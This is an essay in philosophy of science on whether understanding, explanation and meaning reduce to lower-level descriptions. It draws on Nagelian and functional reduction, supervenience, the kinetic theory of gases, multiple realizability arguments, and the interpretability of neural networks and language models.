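# Do understanding, explanation and meaning reduce to lower-level descriptions?

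## Levels of description and what it means to reduce one to another

Reduction is a relation between two descriptions of the same system. A lower-level description concerns the system's parts, such as molecules, cells or transistors. A higher-level description concerns what the parts jointly make up or do, such as a gas at a certain temperature, a person in pain or a computer playing chess. Reducing the higher-level description means deriving it from the lower-level one, identifying the things it mentions with lower-level things, or explaining at the lower level everything it was used to explain. For example, physicists match the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Philosophers have long argued over whether understanding, explanation and meaning can be reduced in a similar way. The question now has practical relevance because researchers study the internals of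 trained AI models to learn how they produce their behaviour.

List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories used to describe or explain the world. One way to make this exact is to sort a system's possible states into groups, treating the states within a group as the same. The coarser the sorting, the higher the level. Levels in this sense need not form a single ranking. List notes that biology and geology may both lie above physics without either lying above the other.

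### A calculator at four levels

Suppose somebody presses 6, +, 7 and = on a pocket calculator that adds in binary, where 6 is 110 and 7 is 111.

At the lowest level, voltages change as transistors switch and charge moves along wires, and some segments of the display then turn dark. An engineer could record every voltage at every instant without using the word "number".

One level up there are logic gates, small groups of transistors whose output is high or low depending on their inputs. The output of an AND gate, for example, is high only when both inputs are high. This description leaves out the exact voltages, so a wire at 2.9 volts and a wire at 3.1 volts both count as "high".

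The level above the gates is an arithmetic procedure. It is the column addition that pupils learn, but in base two instead of base ten, and it works from right to left. In the first column, 0 and 1 make 1. In the second, 1 and 1 make 0, with 1 to carry. In the third, 1, 1 and the carried 1 make 1, with another 1 to carry, which becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 1101, which is 13.

At the top level, the calculator adds. This description leaves out the procedure, since a machine with a big enough table of stored sums would add too. It also introduces a standard of correctness. If the battery is failing and the display shows 12, the calculator has given a wrong answer, but its voltages still obey the same physics.

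The vision scientist David Marr made a division of this kind famous. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he held that the nervous system needs description at four "nearly independent" levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. The levels are not fully independent because they constrain one another. The mechanisms depend on the available hardware, for instance, while the computation depends mostly on the problem to be solved.

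Now suppose a pupil also answers 13. A teacher who says that the pupil understands addition means more than that the pupil got the right answer and carries correctly. The teacher expects the pupil to see that 58 + 67 cannot be 1115 (the result of writing 11 and 15 side by side), to know without recalculating how the total changes if one number grows by ten, and to recognise that a question about apples in two baskets calls for addition. Few people would credit the calculator with any of this just because it adds. The dispute is over what the pupil has beyond correct calculation, and whether one could find it by examining the pupil's brain.

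### Understanding, explanation and meaning

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations, and EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. If understanding consists in doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If understanding consists in having the right internal representation, and the test score is only evidence of that, EQUATION probably understands them better, since nothing in LOOK-UP explicitly represents how distance depends on time. One can also reach that verdict without inspecting either program, because LOOK-UP fails when asked about a time that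 is missing from its table.

Philosophers' accounts of understanding divide along similar lines, though they overlap a good deal:

- *Grasping connections.* To understand something is to see how its elements hang together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces: one can know that it is raining and have no idea why.
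- *Answering what-if questions.* James Woodward spells out the metaphor of "seeing" as the ability to tell how a change in one element would alter the others, or fail to.
- *Compressing many cases.* Here understanding is a compact representation from which one can recover many facts, as opposed to a long list of them. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, draws on this idea in a formal logic of who understands what better than whom.
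- *Having an ability.* Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, among others, stress what a person who understands can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one that is new to the workshop.

On most of these accounts, understanding comes in degrees. Wei gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round, which counts as understanding in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. Chen and colleagues discuss two of the further conditions that some philosophers add: that the model or ability must have the right causal history, and that understanding, at least of some things, requires conscious experience.

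A reduction would have to show different things depending on which account of understanding we choose. If understanding is an inner model, we might find it by examining a system's inner parts. If it is an ability, examining those parts would reveal what causes understanding, but not understanding itself. If it depends on the system's history, we couldn't determine whether the system understands by examining only its present parts.

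Accounts of explanation also differ, as a rusting iron bar illustrates. For Carl Hempel, the dominant figure on the subject in the mid-twentieth century, explaining the rust means deriving the sentence "the bar rusted" from a general law and a statement of the conditions, such as the moist air and the bar's composition. Explanation is then a relation between sentences. On causal accounts, an explanation identifies what the rusting depended on in the world, such as the moist air, without which the bar would not have rusted. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and processes that produced the rust. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce the phenomenon. In the bar, iron atoms lose electrons to oxygen in the presence of water, and the products combine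 into flakes of oxide. Someone who knows this also knows where to intervene, for example by painting the bar.

Two explanations of the same event can compete or be compatible. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, use the example of a bushfire. Lightning and a discarded match are competing explanations, because it is very unlikely that both started the fire. Lightning and climate change are compatible, because they explain the fire at different levels, those of weather and climate. For Robertson and Wilson, removing detail is not enough to create a new level of explanation. Rounding off the decimals in a measurement, for example, gives a coarser description but explains nothing new.

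Philosophers discuss meaning in terms of content, which is what a sentence, a thought or an internal state is about. They distinguish content from its vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries it. In the calculator, a row of high and low voltages is the vehicle and the number thirteen is the content. Nobody doubts that vehicles can be described at a lower level, but it is much less clear why a given vehicle has the content it has or, as Williams and colleagues put it, what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or of cat-shaped things.

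### Three claims under one word

People who call themselves reductionists may be asserting any of three things, and a good part of the quarrel comes from running them together.

The composition claim is that everything consists of lower-level things. Take away the calculator's silicon, plastic and battery, and no separate adding-stuff remains.

The definition claim is that one can define higher-level terms in lower-level ones. This usually requires bridge laws, which are statements that link a term from one level to a term from the other, such as temperature to mean kinetic energy. In List's strict version, one language reduces to another if some translation rule pairs every higher-level sentence with an equivalent lower-level one and preserves the logical relations between sentences. This is a demanding standard, and List reports that it is controversial whether even chemistry, the textbook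 example, reduces to physics. "Adds" is hard to define in terms of voltages because an abacus also adds, without using voltages. Philosophers speak of multiple realization when different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property.

The explanation claim is that lower-level accounts explain everything worth explaining. One can accept the composition claim and reject this one. Robertson and Wilson report that the standard view among philosophers of explanation has gradually become that the best explanation need not be the most fundamental. An interest in mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to the explanation claim either. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as when a neuron fires through the opening and closing of ion channels, and that researchers need not treat the smaller mechanism as more important or more real.

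### Supervenience, and why it settles so little

Nearly everyone grants that higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones, and philosophers call this dependence supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because these supervene on the microphysical details of the canvas, but it need not have the same price.

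The price depends on facts outside the canvas. Bennett (2025) makes the same point about a dollar bill in *Supervenience*. The shapes on the paper supervene locally, on the arrangement of the ink, but whether the paper is a dollar supervenes only globally, on a wider set of facts that includes who printed it. The calculator's display may be similar. Its dark segments depend on the voltages alone, but whether they stand for thirteen plausibly depends on people who use those shapes as numerals.

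With this allowance, almost everyone agrees that mental facts supervene on physical facts in some sense, including Cartesian dualists, who take mind and body to be separate substances. Dualists hold that the laws of nature tie the two together, and that without those laws a physical duplicate of a conscious person might lack consciousness. So one can reject the composition claim and still accept supervenience.

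Reduction requires supervenience, but List gives an argument that makes it doubtful whether supervenience is enough for reduction. Suppose the world could be in infinitely many complete lower-level states. A higher-level sentence such as "Anna is in pain" is true in some of these states and false in the others, and supervenience guarantees that the lower-level facts determine which. A translation would be a lower-level sentence true in exactly the same states. But an infinite set has more subsets than there are whole numbers, while a language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. Almost all sets of states therefore have no sentence that describes them, and List concludes that a translation is the exception.

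This shows that supervenience cannot guarantee a translation, but it is a weaker reason to expect that a given case lacks one, because the sets of states that chemists or psychologists talk about are not chosen at random from all possible sets. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have proved that supervenience implies reducibility under two further conditions. List replies that the more demanding condition, roughly that a single description covers both levels, comes close to assuming bridge laws from the start.

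Bennett adds a more basic complaint, that a supervenience claim describes a pattern without explaining it. For example, the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes trivially on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because the arithmetic could never be different. So the parties can agree on supervenience without settling most of their dispute, which is mainly about the definition claim and the explanation claim.

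### The levels of a neural network

A chatbot or an image classifier is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation whose settings come from training on examples. Its basic unit is the neuron, which only loosely resembles the cell of that name. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function (replacing negative totals with zero, for example) and outputs one number. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer works on numbers from the layers before it.

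A neuron-level description gives all these numbers and weights, while a physical description gives voltages, as it did for the calculator. The neuron-level description isn't physical, because the same network can run on different makes of chip, one chip computes many neurons in turn, and nobody could find a neuron by looking at the chip under a microscope.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as redness, a vertical edge or a positive tone. Early work on image models suggested that single neurons might stand for single features. Many researchers now think that networks hold features "in superposition", spread across many neurons at once, and they look for them as directions. A layer of a thousand neurons outputs a thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture, say 0.6 of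 one neuron's output minus 0.8 of another's, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for the property in the world (the content) and for the direction inside the network (the vehicle).

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a procedure. In an image model, parts that respond to wheels and parts that respond to windows might feed into another part that responds to cars. A feature-level explanation would then be that the network classified the picture as a car because it detected wheels below windows. A neuron-level explanation would describe the same event as a few million multiplications.

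A trained network differs from the calculator in one large way, which is that nobody designed its procedures. Engineers drew the calculator's gates before anybody built it, so the translation between its levels was there from the start. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have the full neuron-level description and must work out the higher-level ones.

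### Five positions

Reductionists hold that understanding, explanation and meaning will turn out to be derivable from lower-level facts or identical to them, much as temperature did. Defenders of autonomy agree that these things depend on lower-level facts, but hold that higher-level explanations are good ones that no lower-level account can replace. Others argue that meaning and understanding depend on a system's history, its surroundings or a community of speakers, so even a complete description of its inner workings would miss them. On the pattern view, words such as "believes" and "understands" pick out patterns in the lower-level facts, and these patterns are real because an observer who knows them can predict the system without tracking its parts. Eliminativists think that talk of understanding belongs to a mistaken or dispensable theory, and that a better science will drop it without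 reducing it.

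## The case that higher-level notions reduce

Reductionists draw their hopes from cases like temperature. In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam used such cases as the basis of a programme for all of science in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*. They sorted everything into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Anything above the bottom level has parts that belong to the level below. They proposed that a theory about the wholes at each level will eventually reduce to a theory about their parts. By this they meant the explanation claim, which requires the theory of the parts to account for every observation that the theory of the wholes accounts for, without more complexity than its extra explanatory power justifies.

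They agreed that it would be absurd to derive a law of psychology straight from atomic physics, but one reduction can build on another. If the behaviour of neurons explains psychological laws, biochemistry explains the behaviour of neurons, and atomic physics explains the biochemistry, then psychology has in principle reduced to atomic physics. This would hold even though nobody could ever predict a person's next action from that person's particles.

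Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that one can easily fake a reduction by defining a new lower-level term using the very property to be explained. If we call an atom "Tran" when it belongs to a transparent substance, we can say that a glass of water is transparent because its atoms are Tran, but we have only hidden the word "transparent" inside a new one. They therefore required the theory at each level to keep to the terms that scientists normally use there, such as mass-energy and electric charge for particles. The same rule would stop anyone from explaining a pupil's grasp of arithmetic by "addition-understanding neurons".

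Given that rule, whether a particular reduction exists is a question of fact, and Oppenheim and Putnam went through the successes level by level. Some of their best cases came from the chemistry of heredity. For psychology, they cited a neural explanation of the Weber–Fechner law, which relates the strength of a sensation to the strength of the stimulus. They also cited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's logical networks, which had about 10,000 on–off elements, when the brain was estimated to have about ten billion neurons. Such a network can carry out any fixed sequence of logical steps, so neuron-like parts could do some of what minds do, but physiologists still had to test whether brains do it that way. For social groups, they counted Gresham's law (bad money drives out good) as a reduction that economists already accept, because economists explain it by the preferences and choices of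 individuals. That explanation goes down only one level, from groups to individuals, and preferences are themselves mental.

Oppenheim and Putnam called the unity of science a working hypothesis because they didn't think they had proved it. As indirect support, they pointed out that wholes form from parts in evolution, in the growth of an organism and in the laboratory, so it is natural to look among the parts for the causes of what the wholes do. They also wrote that belief in irreducibility "has yet to yield a single accepted scientific theory". That remark is still a good reason to look for lower-level explanations first, but a weaker reason to expect that we'll find them. Putnam later became one of the best-known critics of reduction.

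### Connecting the vocabularies and deriving the laws

Most discussions of how a reduction works start from Ernest Nagel's 1961 account. Hüttemann and Love's *Reduction* identifies two formal conditions in it. The first, connectability, requires bridge laws that link any term found only in the higher-level theory to terms in the lower-level theory. The second, derivability, requires the higher-level laws to follow logically from the lower-level laws and the bridge laws together. Optics seems to fit this account. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, together with the bridge law that light waves are a kind of electromagnetic radiation, implies the wave theory's account of how light travels. For Nagel, a reduction of this sort was an explanation in Hempel's sense, but of a whole theory rather than a particular fact.

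The usual example is a gas, and the derivation is short enough to go through in full. The higher-level law is

*pV* = *NkT*

where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. The lower-level theory is Newtonian mechanics applied to molecules.

Suppose a cubic box with sides of length *L* contains molecules that can be treated as points of mass *m*, which exert no forces on one another and bounce off the walls without losing speed. One molecule is moving towards the right-hand wall, and *u* is its velocity in that direction. When it hits the wall, this velocity changes from *u* to −*u*, so the wall receives momentum 2*mu*. The molecule then travels to the opposite wall and back, a distance of 2*L*, before it hits the same wall again, which takes 2*L*/*u*. Force is momentum delivered per unit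 of time, so the molecule's average force on the wall is 2*mu* divided by 2*L*/*u*, or *mu*²/*L*. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is *L*², so the molecule contributes *mu*²/*L*³ to the pressure. This equals *mu*²/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box.

Adding up all *N* molecules gives *pV* = *Nm* × (the mean of *u*²). The molecules have no preferred direction, so motion towards this wall accounts on average for a third of the square of a molecule's full speed *v*. Hence *pV* = ⅓*Nm* × (the mean of *v*²). If we write *K* for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, which is the mean of ½*mv*², this becomes

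*pV* = ⅔*NK*

So far everything has been mechanics and averaging, and the word "temperature" hasn't come up. To get from here to the gas law we need the bridge law

*K* = (3/2)*kT*

Substitute it and the result is *pV* = *NkT*.

The bridge law also gives numbers. At 300 K, a warm room, *K* is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. Its typical speed is the square root of 2*K*/*m*, which comes to about 517 metres per second. (This is the root-mean-square speed, a kind of average in which fast molecules count for more.)

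Molecular motion explains why a sealed can builds up pressure in a fire, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. It also explains Dalton's law, which says that each gas in a mixture contributes its pressure independently of the others. Reductions can also support the lower-level theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, recovering the successful predictions of optics helped Maxwell's theory gain acceptance.

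### Repairing the model

Nagel's original model is too strict. No real gas obeys *pV* = *NkT* exactly, because molecules take up room and act on one another at a distance. *Kinetic theory of gases* notes that accurate treatments of dense gases include both effects. But if the gas law is strictly false, no true theory of molecules can entail it, and the derivation above worked only because it assumed molecules with no size. Other reductions have the same problem. Hüttemann and Love point out that Newtonian mechanics and special relativity give different values for the momentum of a fast particle, so one cannot deduce the first from the second.

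Kenneth Schaffner proposed in the 1960s that scientists derive a corrected version of the old law instead, one that closely resembles the original. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend an account of this kind in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010). To reduce the gas law, one adds assumptions about the case (a thin gas, in a box, at equilibrium) to mechanics and derives *pV* = ⅔*NK*. One then uses the bridge law to restate this result in terms of temperature, and shows that it is strongly analogous to the law found by experiment. The added assumptions must not entail that law on their own, or mechanics would contribute nothing. On this version, it is no longer a problem that real gases depart from the ideal gas law, because including the size and attraction of the molecules gives a law that fits dense gases better and approaches *pV* = *NkT* as the gas thins out.

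New Wave reductionists, among them Paul Churchland and John Bickle, place reductions on a scale by the strength of the analogy. At one end the old theory survives almost intact. At the other the resemblance is so weak that scientists drop the old theory's objects, as they did with phlogiston. Eliminativists expect the same for talk of understanding. Nobody has found a sharp boundary on this scale, so it is unclear how strong the analogy must be. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues think that such worries are substantive philosophical questions and not refutations of the model, which seems right, though it leaves the questions unanswered.

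The bare definition of reduction also has odd formal consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* lists several. Any theory follows from itself, so any theory reduces to itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every theory reduces to every inconsistent one. Nagel's informal conditions give some protection against these results. They require, for example, that the theories and bridge laws be well established and that the lower-level theory suggest improvements to the higher-level one. Oppenheim and Putnam's definition excludes self-reduction outright, because it requires the higher-level theory to contain terms that the lower-level theory lacks.

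The direction of the reduction also depends on more than the algebra. Kuipers (2022), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, objects that the usual link between temperature and kinetic energy also permits a "reduction" the other way. If we start from *pV* = *NkT* and replace *kT* with ⅔*K*, we derive the molecular equation from the gas law. The molecules are more basic because the gas consists of them and because the theory of molecules also covers cases where the gas law fails.

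The bridge law itself still needs justification. Nagel considered three possibilities: that a bridge law is true by the meanings of its words, that it is a convention, and that it states an empirical fact. The first seems unlikely, since people used thermometers without any notion of molecular energy. Oliver does call the ideal gas law a "definitional necessity", but only given the assumptions of kinetic theory, which took considerable work to discover. If the bridge law is a convention, the reduction holds because we decided that it should. If it is an empirical fact, no experiment tests it directly. An experimenter might find that temperature and molecular energy always rise together, but the readings would be the same whether these were two quantities or one quantity with two names.

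Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, scientists already have the gas law and the molecular equation and work out which bridge law would connect them. Lorenzetti (2024) argues in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction* that this alone would make reduction trivial, because one could always choose bridge laws to suit. Lorenzetti's solution is to define a quantity by its role in laws. Suppose that to be temperature is to be related to the pressure and volume of a gas as *T* is in *pV* = *NkT*. The molecular equation relates mean kinetic energy to pressure and volume in the same way, apart from a constant factor, and this is the reason to accept the bridge law.

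This is a decent answer, but the reduction of gas temperature is less complete than its fame suggests. Needham (2010), in *Nagel's analysis of reduction*, defends part of Nagel's account but denies that the temperature of a gas reduces to mean kinetic energy. One reason for doubt is that if all the molecules in a jet of gas fly the same way at 500 metres per second, each has plenty of kinetic energy, yet the gas may be very cold. The bridge law needs a gas at equilibrium with no overall motion, and a full reduction would have to state those conditions in lower-level terms too. Thermodynamics also includes more than the gas law. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of its second law, which implies that heat doesn't flow by itself from cold things to hot ones, and judged them only partially successful.

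### Defining a notion by what it does

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that bridge laws themselves need explaining. Suppose neuroscientists establish the bridge law that people feel pain when, and only when, a certain neural state occurs. They could then derive laws about pain from laws about that state, as Nagel required. But nobody would know why that state goes with pain and not with an itch.

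Kim's alternative is functional reduction, which Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, sets out in three steps:

1. Define the higher-level property by its causal role. To be a gene, for example, is to be a mechanism that encodes and transmits genetic information.
2. Find out what performs that role. In organisms on Earth, DNA does.
3. Explain how it manages to. For DNA, this is the job of molecular biology.

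The method defines being in pain as being in a state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes winces and groans. In humans, stimulation of the nerve fibres called C-fibres has those causes and effects. Jones's C-fibres are active, so Jones is in pain. This answers the question about itches, because any state with the causes and effects of pain is pain, and no further link between C-fibre stimulation and pain is needed.

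Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, thinks Kim was right to include the explaining step, even though the argument about Jones works without it. If the step were left out, someone could hold that nothing explains why DNA transmits genetic information, and a physicalist can't accept that. Endicott adds that such explanations always appeal to parts. For instance, water expands when it freezes because hydrogen bonds then hold its molecules in an open arrangement that takes up more room. We couldn't learn this just from knowing that H₂O fills the role of water.

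Does the method show that pain *is* the activity of C-fibres? That depends on the definition. If "pain" names whatever fills the role, then in humans the two are identical. If it names the property of having something or other that fills the role, an octopus with quite different nerves can share the property, and we have an explanation without an identity. Kim favoured identity and accepted what follows from it, that human pain, lizard pain and octopus pain reduce separately. (Kim also argued that higher-level properties distinct from physical ones would have no causal work left to do, a charge that defenders of autonomy have to meet.)

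To reduce a pupil's understanding of addition, we would first have to define its role. Lessons, counting and worked examples bring the state about, and it leads the pupil to answer new sums correctly and do other things the teacher expects, such as rejecting 1115 as the answer to 58 + 67. The definition also has to include the state's connections with other states, since a pupil who understands addition but wants to annoy the teacher may write 1115 anyway.

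Next we would look for what fills the role in the pupil's brain, which might be one mechanism or several working together. We could test this by checking whether pupils gain and lose the abilities together. A pupil who could no longer carry but could still tell that 1115 is far too big would be evidence for at least two mechanisms. Perhaps one mechanism works through the columns while another roughly estimates the answer, putting 58 + 67 somewhere near 120. When careless column work yields 1115, the two results conflict and the pupil checks the sum again. This sketch is invented, and the real explanation is bound to be messier. But if neuroscientists had the real explanation in that much detail, reductionists would say that the neuroscientists had found what the pupil's understanding consists in, and that asking whether the pupil *really* understands would be like asking whether a gas with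 fast molecules is really hot.

Most objections will be to the first step, the definition. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends on the pupil's history, or on the community that taught the pupil what number words mean, will say that the method has reduced something else. The definition may also be circular, because the role mentions wanting, knowing and recognising, which are mental too. David Lewis avoids this by defining all the mental terms at once. He writes out the whole theory of how such states interact, replaces the mental words with blanks, and looks for a set of physical states that fits all the blanks together. Kim thought that the three steps worked for thinking and believing but not for the way pain feels, hence the "near enough" in the title. So if understanding addition requires conscious experience, as some philosophers whom Chen and colleagues discuss would say, Kim's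 method leaves part of it out.

### Levels as features of our maps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, defends a version of reductionism that needs neither bridge laws nor definitions. His 2008 essay *Reductionism* recounts an argument with a man who said he had been a naval gunner. The man insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because Newtonian mechanics governs things at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that the relativistic answer is always more accurate, though it may take too long to compute. The man had mistaken a difference between two methods of calculation for a difference between two parts of the world.

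Yudkowsky thinks that people make the same mistake about levels in general. An engineer's model of a Boeing 747 includes wings and airflow but no quarks. A model containing only fundamental particles and forces would predict the flight even better, if any computer could run it. Somebody who studied that model could work out the positions of the wings. So the aeroplane does have wings, but physics contains no additional causes that correspond to wings or lift. Yudkowsky thinks the different levels exist only in our models of reality, which itself has a single level.

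This is the composition claim with part of the explanation claim attached, and it is hard to fault as a reply to the gunner. But it doesn't explain why some maps work. Suppose we sorted the quarks of a 747 into a million groups at random and tried to predict the flight from the average position of each group. We would fail, while the engineer predicts it very well from a handful of quantities. The engineer has found something that the random sorter has missed, and it was true of the aeroplane before anyone drew a map. Yudkowsky could answer that this too is implicit in the facts about particles, and it presumably is. But then some of those facts make wings and airflow worth mentioning, so levels are not just a convenience of ours.

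The essay also offers limited help with meaning. A map is about its territory and can be wrong about it, so it already has content. Someone who wants to reduce content to lower-level facts cannot use maps to explain what levels are without also explaining how maps have content.

### Language models as evidence

Physicalism about the mind has long had many supporters but few worked-out examples. Andy Masley, in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, reports that 52% of professional philosophers, and 60% of philosophers of mind, accept or lean towards it. Sripada (2026), a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* that until recently most educated people accepted physicalism but had almost no idea how the mind's most important capacities work. Sripada thinks large language models, the networks behind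 today's chatbots, have begun to change this.

The argument concerns two capacities that seemed beyond mechanistic explanation, open-ended conversation and general reasoning. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never vary them to answer the sense of what people said to it. Noam Chomsky held that we were no closer than Descartes to understanding how speakers produce remarks that are new, fit the situation and are not mere responses to a stimulus, and that science might never explain it. Jerry Fodor, himself a physicalist, was similarly pessimistic about general reasoning. He thought it had no separate parts for a scientist to study, because what a person concludes may depend on anything else the person knows. Language models now converse fluently about nearly anything and reason at a human level on complex tasks. Sripada considers them an existence proof that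 a mechanism can do these things.

They remove one argument against reduction, that no mechanism *could* do this, but they don't supply the reduction. In Kim's terms, engineers have built something that fills a large part of the role, but how it does so is still mostly unexplained. Chomsky had no such system to study. Sripada is clear that building one is not the same as understanding it, but points out that researchers can now inspect it, disturb it, retrain it or damage parts of it to see what changes.

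Sripada also thinks language models and people have probably converged on some of the same principles. If so, explaining one would bring us close to explaining the other. This claim is more speculative. *LLMorphism* (2026) warns against inferring from human-like text that human thought works as a language model does, since different processes may produce similar output. Sripada's existence proof doesn't depend on that inference, but the hope of learning about people from models does, and only comparing the mechanisms can justify that hope.

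If the explanation does arrive, Sripada expects us to lose some of our awe at the mind. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, describes a relevant distinction between explanations that deflate a phenomenon and explanations that don't. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, kept a conversation going by repeating what people typed with small changes, and anyone who learns this sees that there was less to the conversation than there seemed. The kinetic theory explained what the temperature of a gas consists in, but it didn't deflate heat, since hot gases still burn people.

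## The case that higher-level explanations stand on their own

Most defenders of autonomy are physicalists. They accept the composition claim but reject the explanation claim, because they think replacing a good explanation in psychology or economics with an account of neurons or particles would lose something. Hilary Putnam, who helped write the reductionists' programme in 1958, was arguing against reduction by 1967.

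### A peg and a copper atom

Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, involves a peg and a board. As Sober (1999) describes it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, the board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. The peg is a cube with 15/16-inch sides, and it goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is geometrical. The peg is slightly narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. If the peg and board are both rigid, this explanation holds whether they are made of wood, steel or glass.

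In principle, one could instead use the position and velocity of every particle to calculate that the peg will jam in the round hole. Putnam was willing to call this either a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. The calculation buries the few facts that matter among a vast number that don't, and it applies only to this peg. Putnam held that a more general explanation is objectively better, because scientists look for laws and general explanations reveal them.

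Sober replies that explaining too much is different from failing to explain. Citing the peg's green colour would not explain why it went through the square hole, because the colour has no effect on where the peg goes, but the particles do have an effect. Similarly, if several ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer and different brands contain different ones, the chemistry of one smoker's cigarettes still explains that smoker's cancer. Ned Block makes the related point in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) that only the lower-level account explains why a solid is rigid, or what happens when a peg crumbles.

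Sober seems right about this, so the peg example doesn't show that lower-level explanations fail. It does show that the geometrical explanation makes clear which changes to the peg would have made no difference, which is hard to see from the calculation.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch asks why a single copper atom is at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square, London. He answers that Churchill served as prime minister in the House of Commons nearby, that Churchill's leadership contributed to the Allied victory in the Second World War, that people honour such leaders with statues, and that sculptors traditionally use bronze, which contains copper. A computer with a complete physical description of the world at some earlier time might predict that the atom would end up there, but Deutsch thinks that someone who followed the prediction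 collision by collision still wouldn't know why.

A reductionist can answer that the war and the statue are implicit in the prediction, as the wings are implicit in Yudkowsky's particle model of a 747. Perhaps they are, but one would need the concepts of a war and a statue to find them there. Which level can give a good answer also depends on the question, even for the same atoms. Churchill's career doesn't explain why *this* copper atom is in the statue's nose and not one of the others that ended up in its shoes. The explanation, if there is one, lies in how the molten bronze flowed into the mould.

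### Money and the long "or"

These examples concern the explanation claim. They leave open whether "rigid" and "statue" might have enormously long definitions in terms of particles, which nobody would ever want to use. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that definitions of that sort couldn't support a reduction anyway. (The special sciences are all the sciences apart from basic physics.) Fodor's main example was Gresham's law (bad money drives out good), which Oppenheim and Putnam had counted as a success for reduction. Fodor asked what it would take to reduce the law to physics. The argument goes like this:

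1. A reduction of the kind Nagel described needs a bridge law for each term in Gresham's law. So there must be a physical description that fits all monetary exchanges and nothing else.
2. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, so each has some physical description. But some people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A description that fits all of these will take the form "an event like this, or like this, or like this", and so on at great length.
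3. A bridge law has to hold for every monetary exchange that there *could* be, including those in currencies nobody has invented. So the list has no natural end.
4. Laws apply to kinds, which are the groupings that a science needs in order to state its laws. Plenty of groupings are not kinds. For example, many things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about such things as a group.
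5. The long list of ways to pay is not a kind in physics. No physical law mentions it.
6. So the statement that links "monetary exchange" to the list is not a bridge law, and the reduction fails.

Fodor allowed that some physical kind might match all the monetary exchanges that ever take place, but he said this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

Fodor argues that joining laws with "or" does not produce another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat. It is true, but hardly a law, that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. So even if one physical law covered wampum, another coins and another cheques, on Fodor's view joining them would not rescue the reduction by creating a physical version of Gresham's law. He admits that one could insist on calling such combinations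 laws, but then we could no longer say that kinds are whatever appears in laws.

Fodor accepted that every particular payment is a physical event with a physical explanation. He thought reduction should aim to find the physical mechanisms by which events follow higher-level laws, and one law can have many such mechanisms. This also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. If exceptionless bridge laws tied psychology to exceptionless physical laws, psychological laws would have no exceptions either. But a pupil who understands addition and wants to answer correctly will sometimes fail because of a sudden headache. A physiologist can explain the mistake, and no psychologist would revise a theory of how people do arithmetic because of it.

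Putnam had made a similar argument about pain in 1967. If pain is a brain state, there must be one physical-chemical state that occurs in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. Fodor added that computers might one day have psychological states without having neurons.

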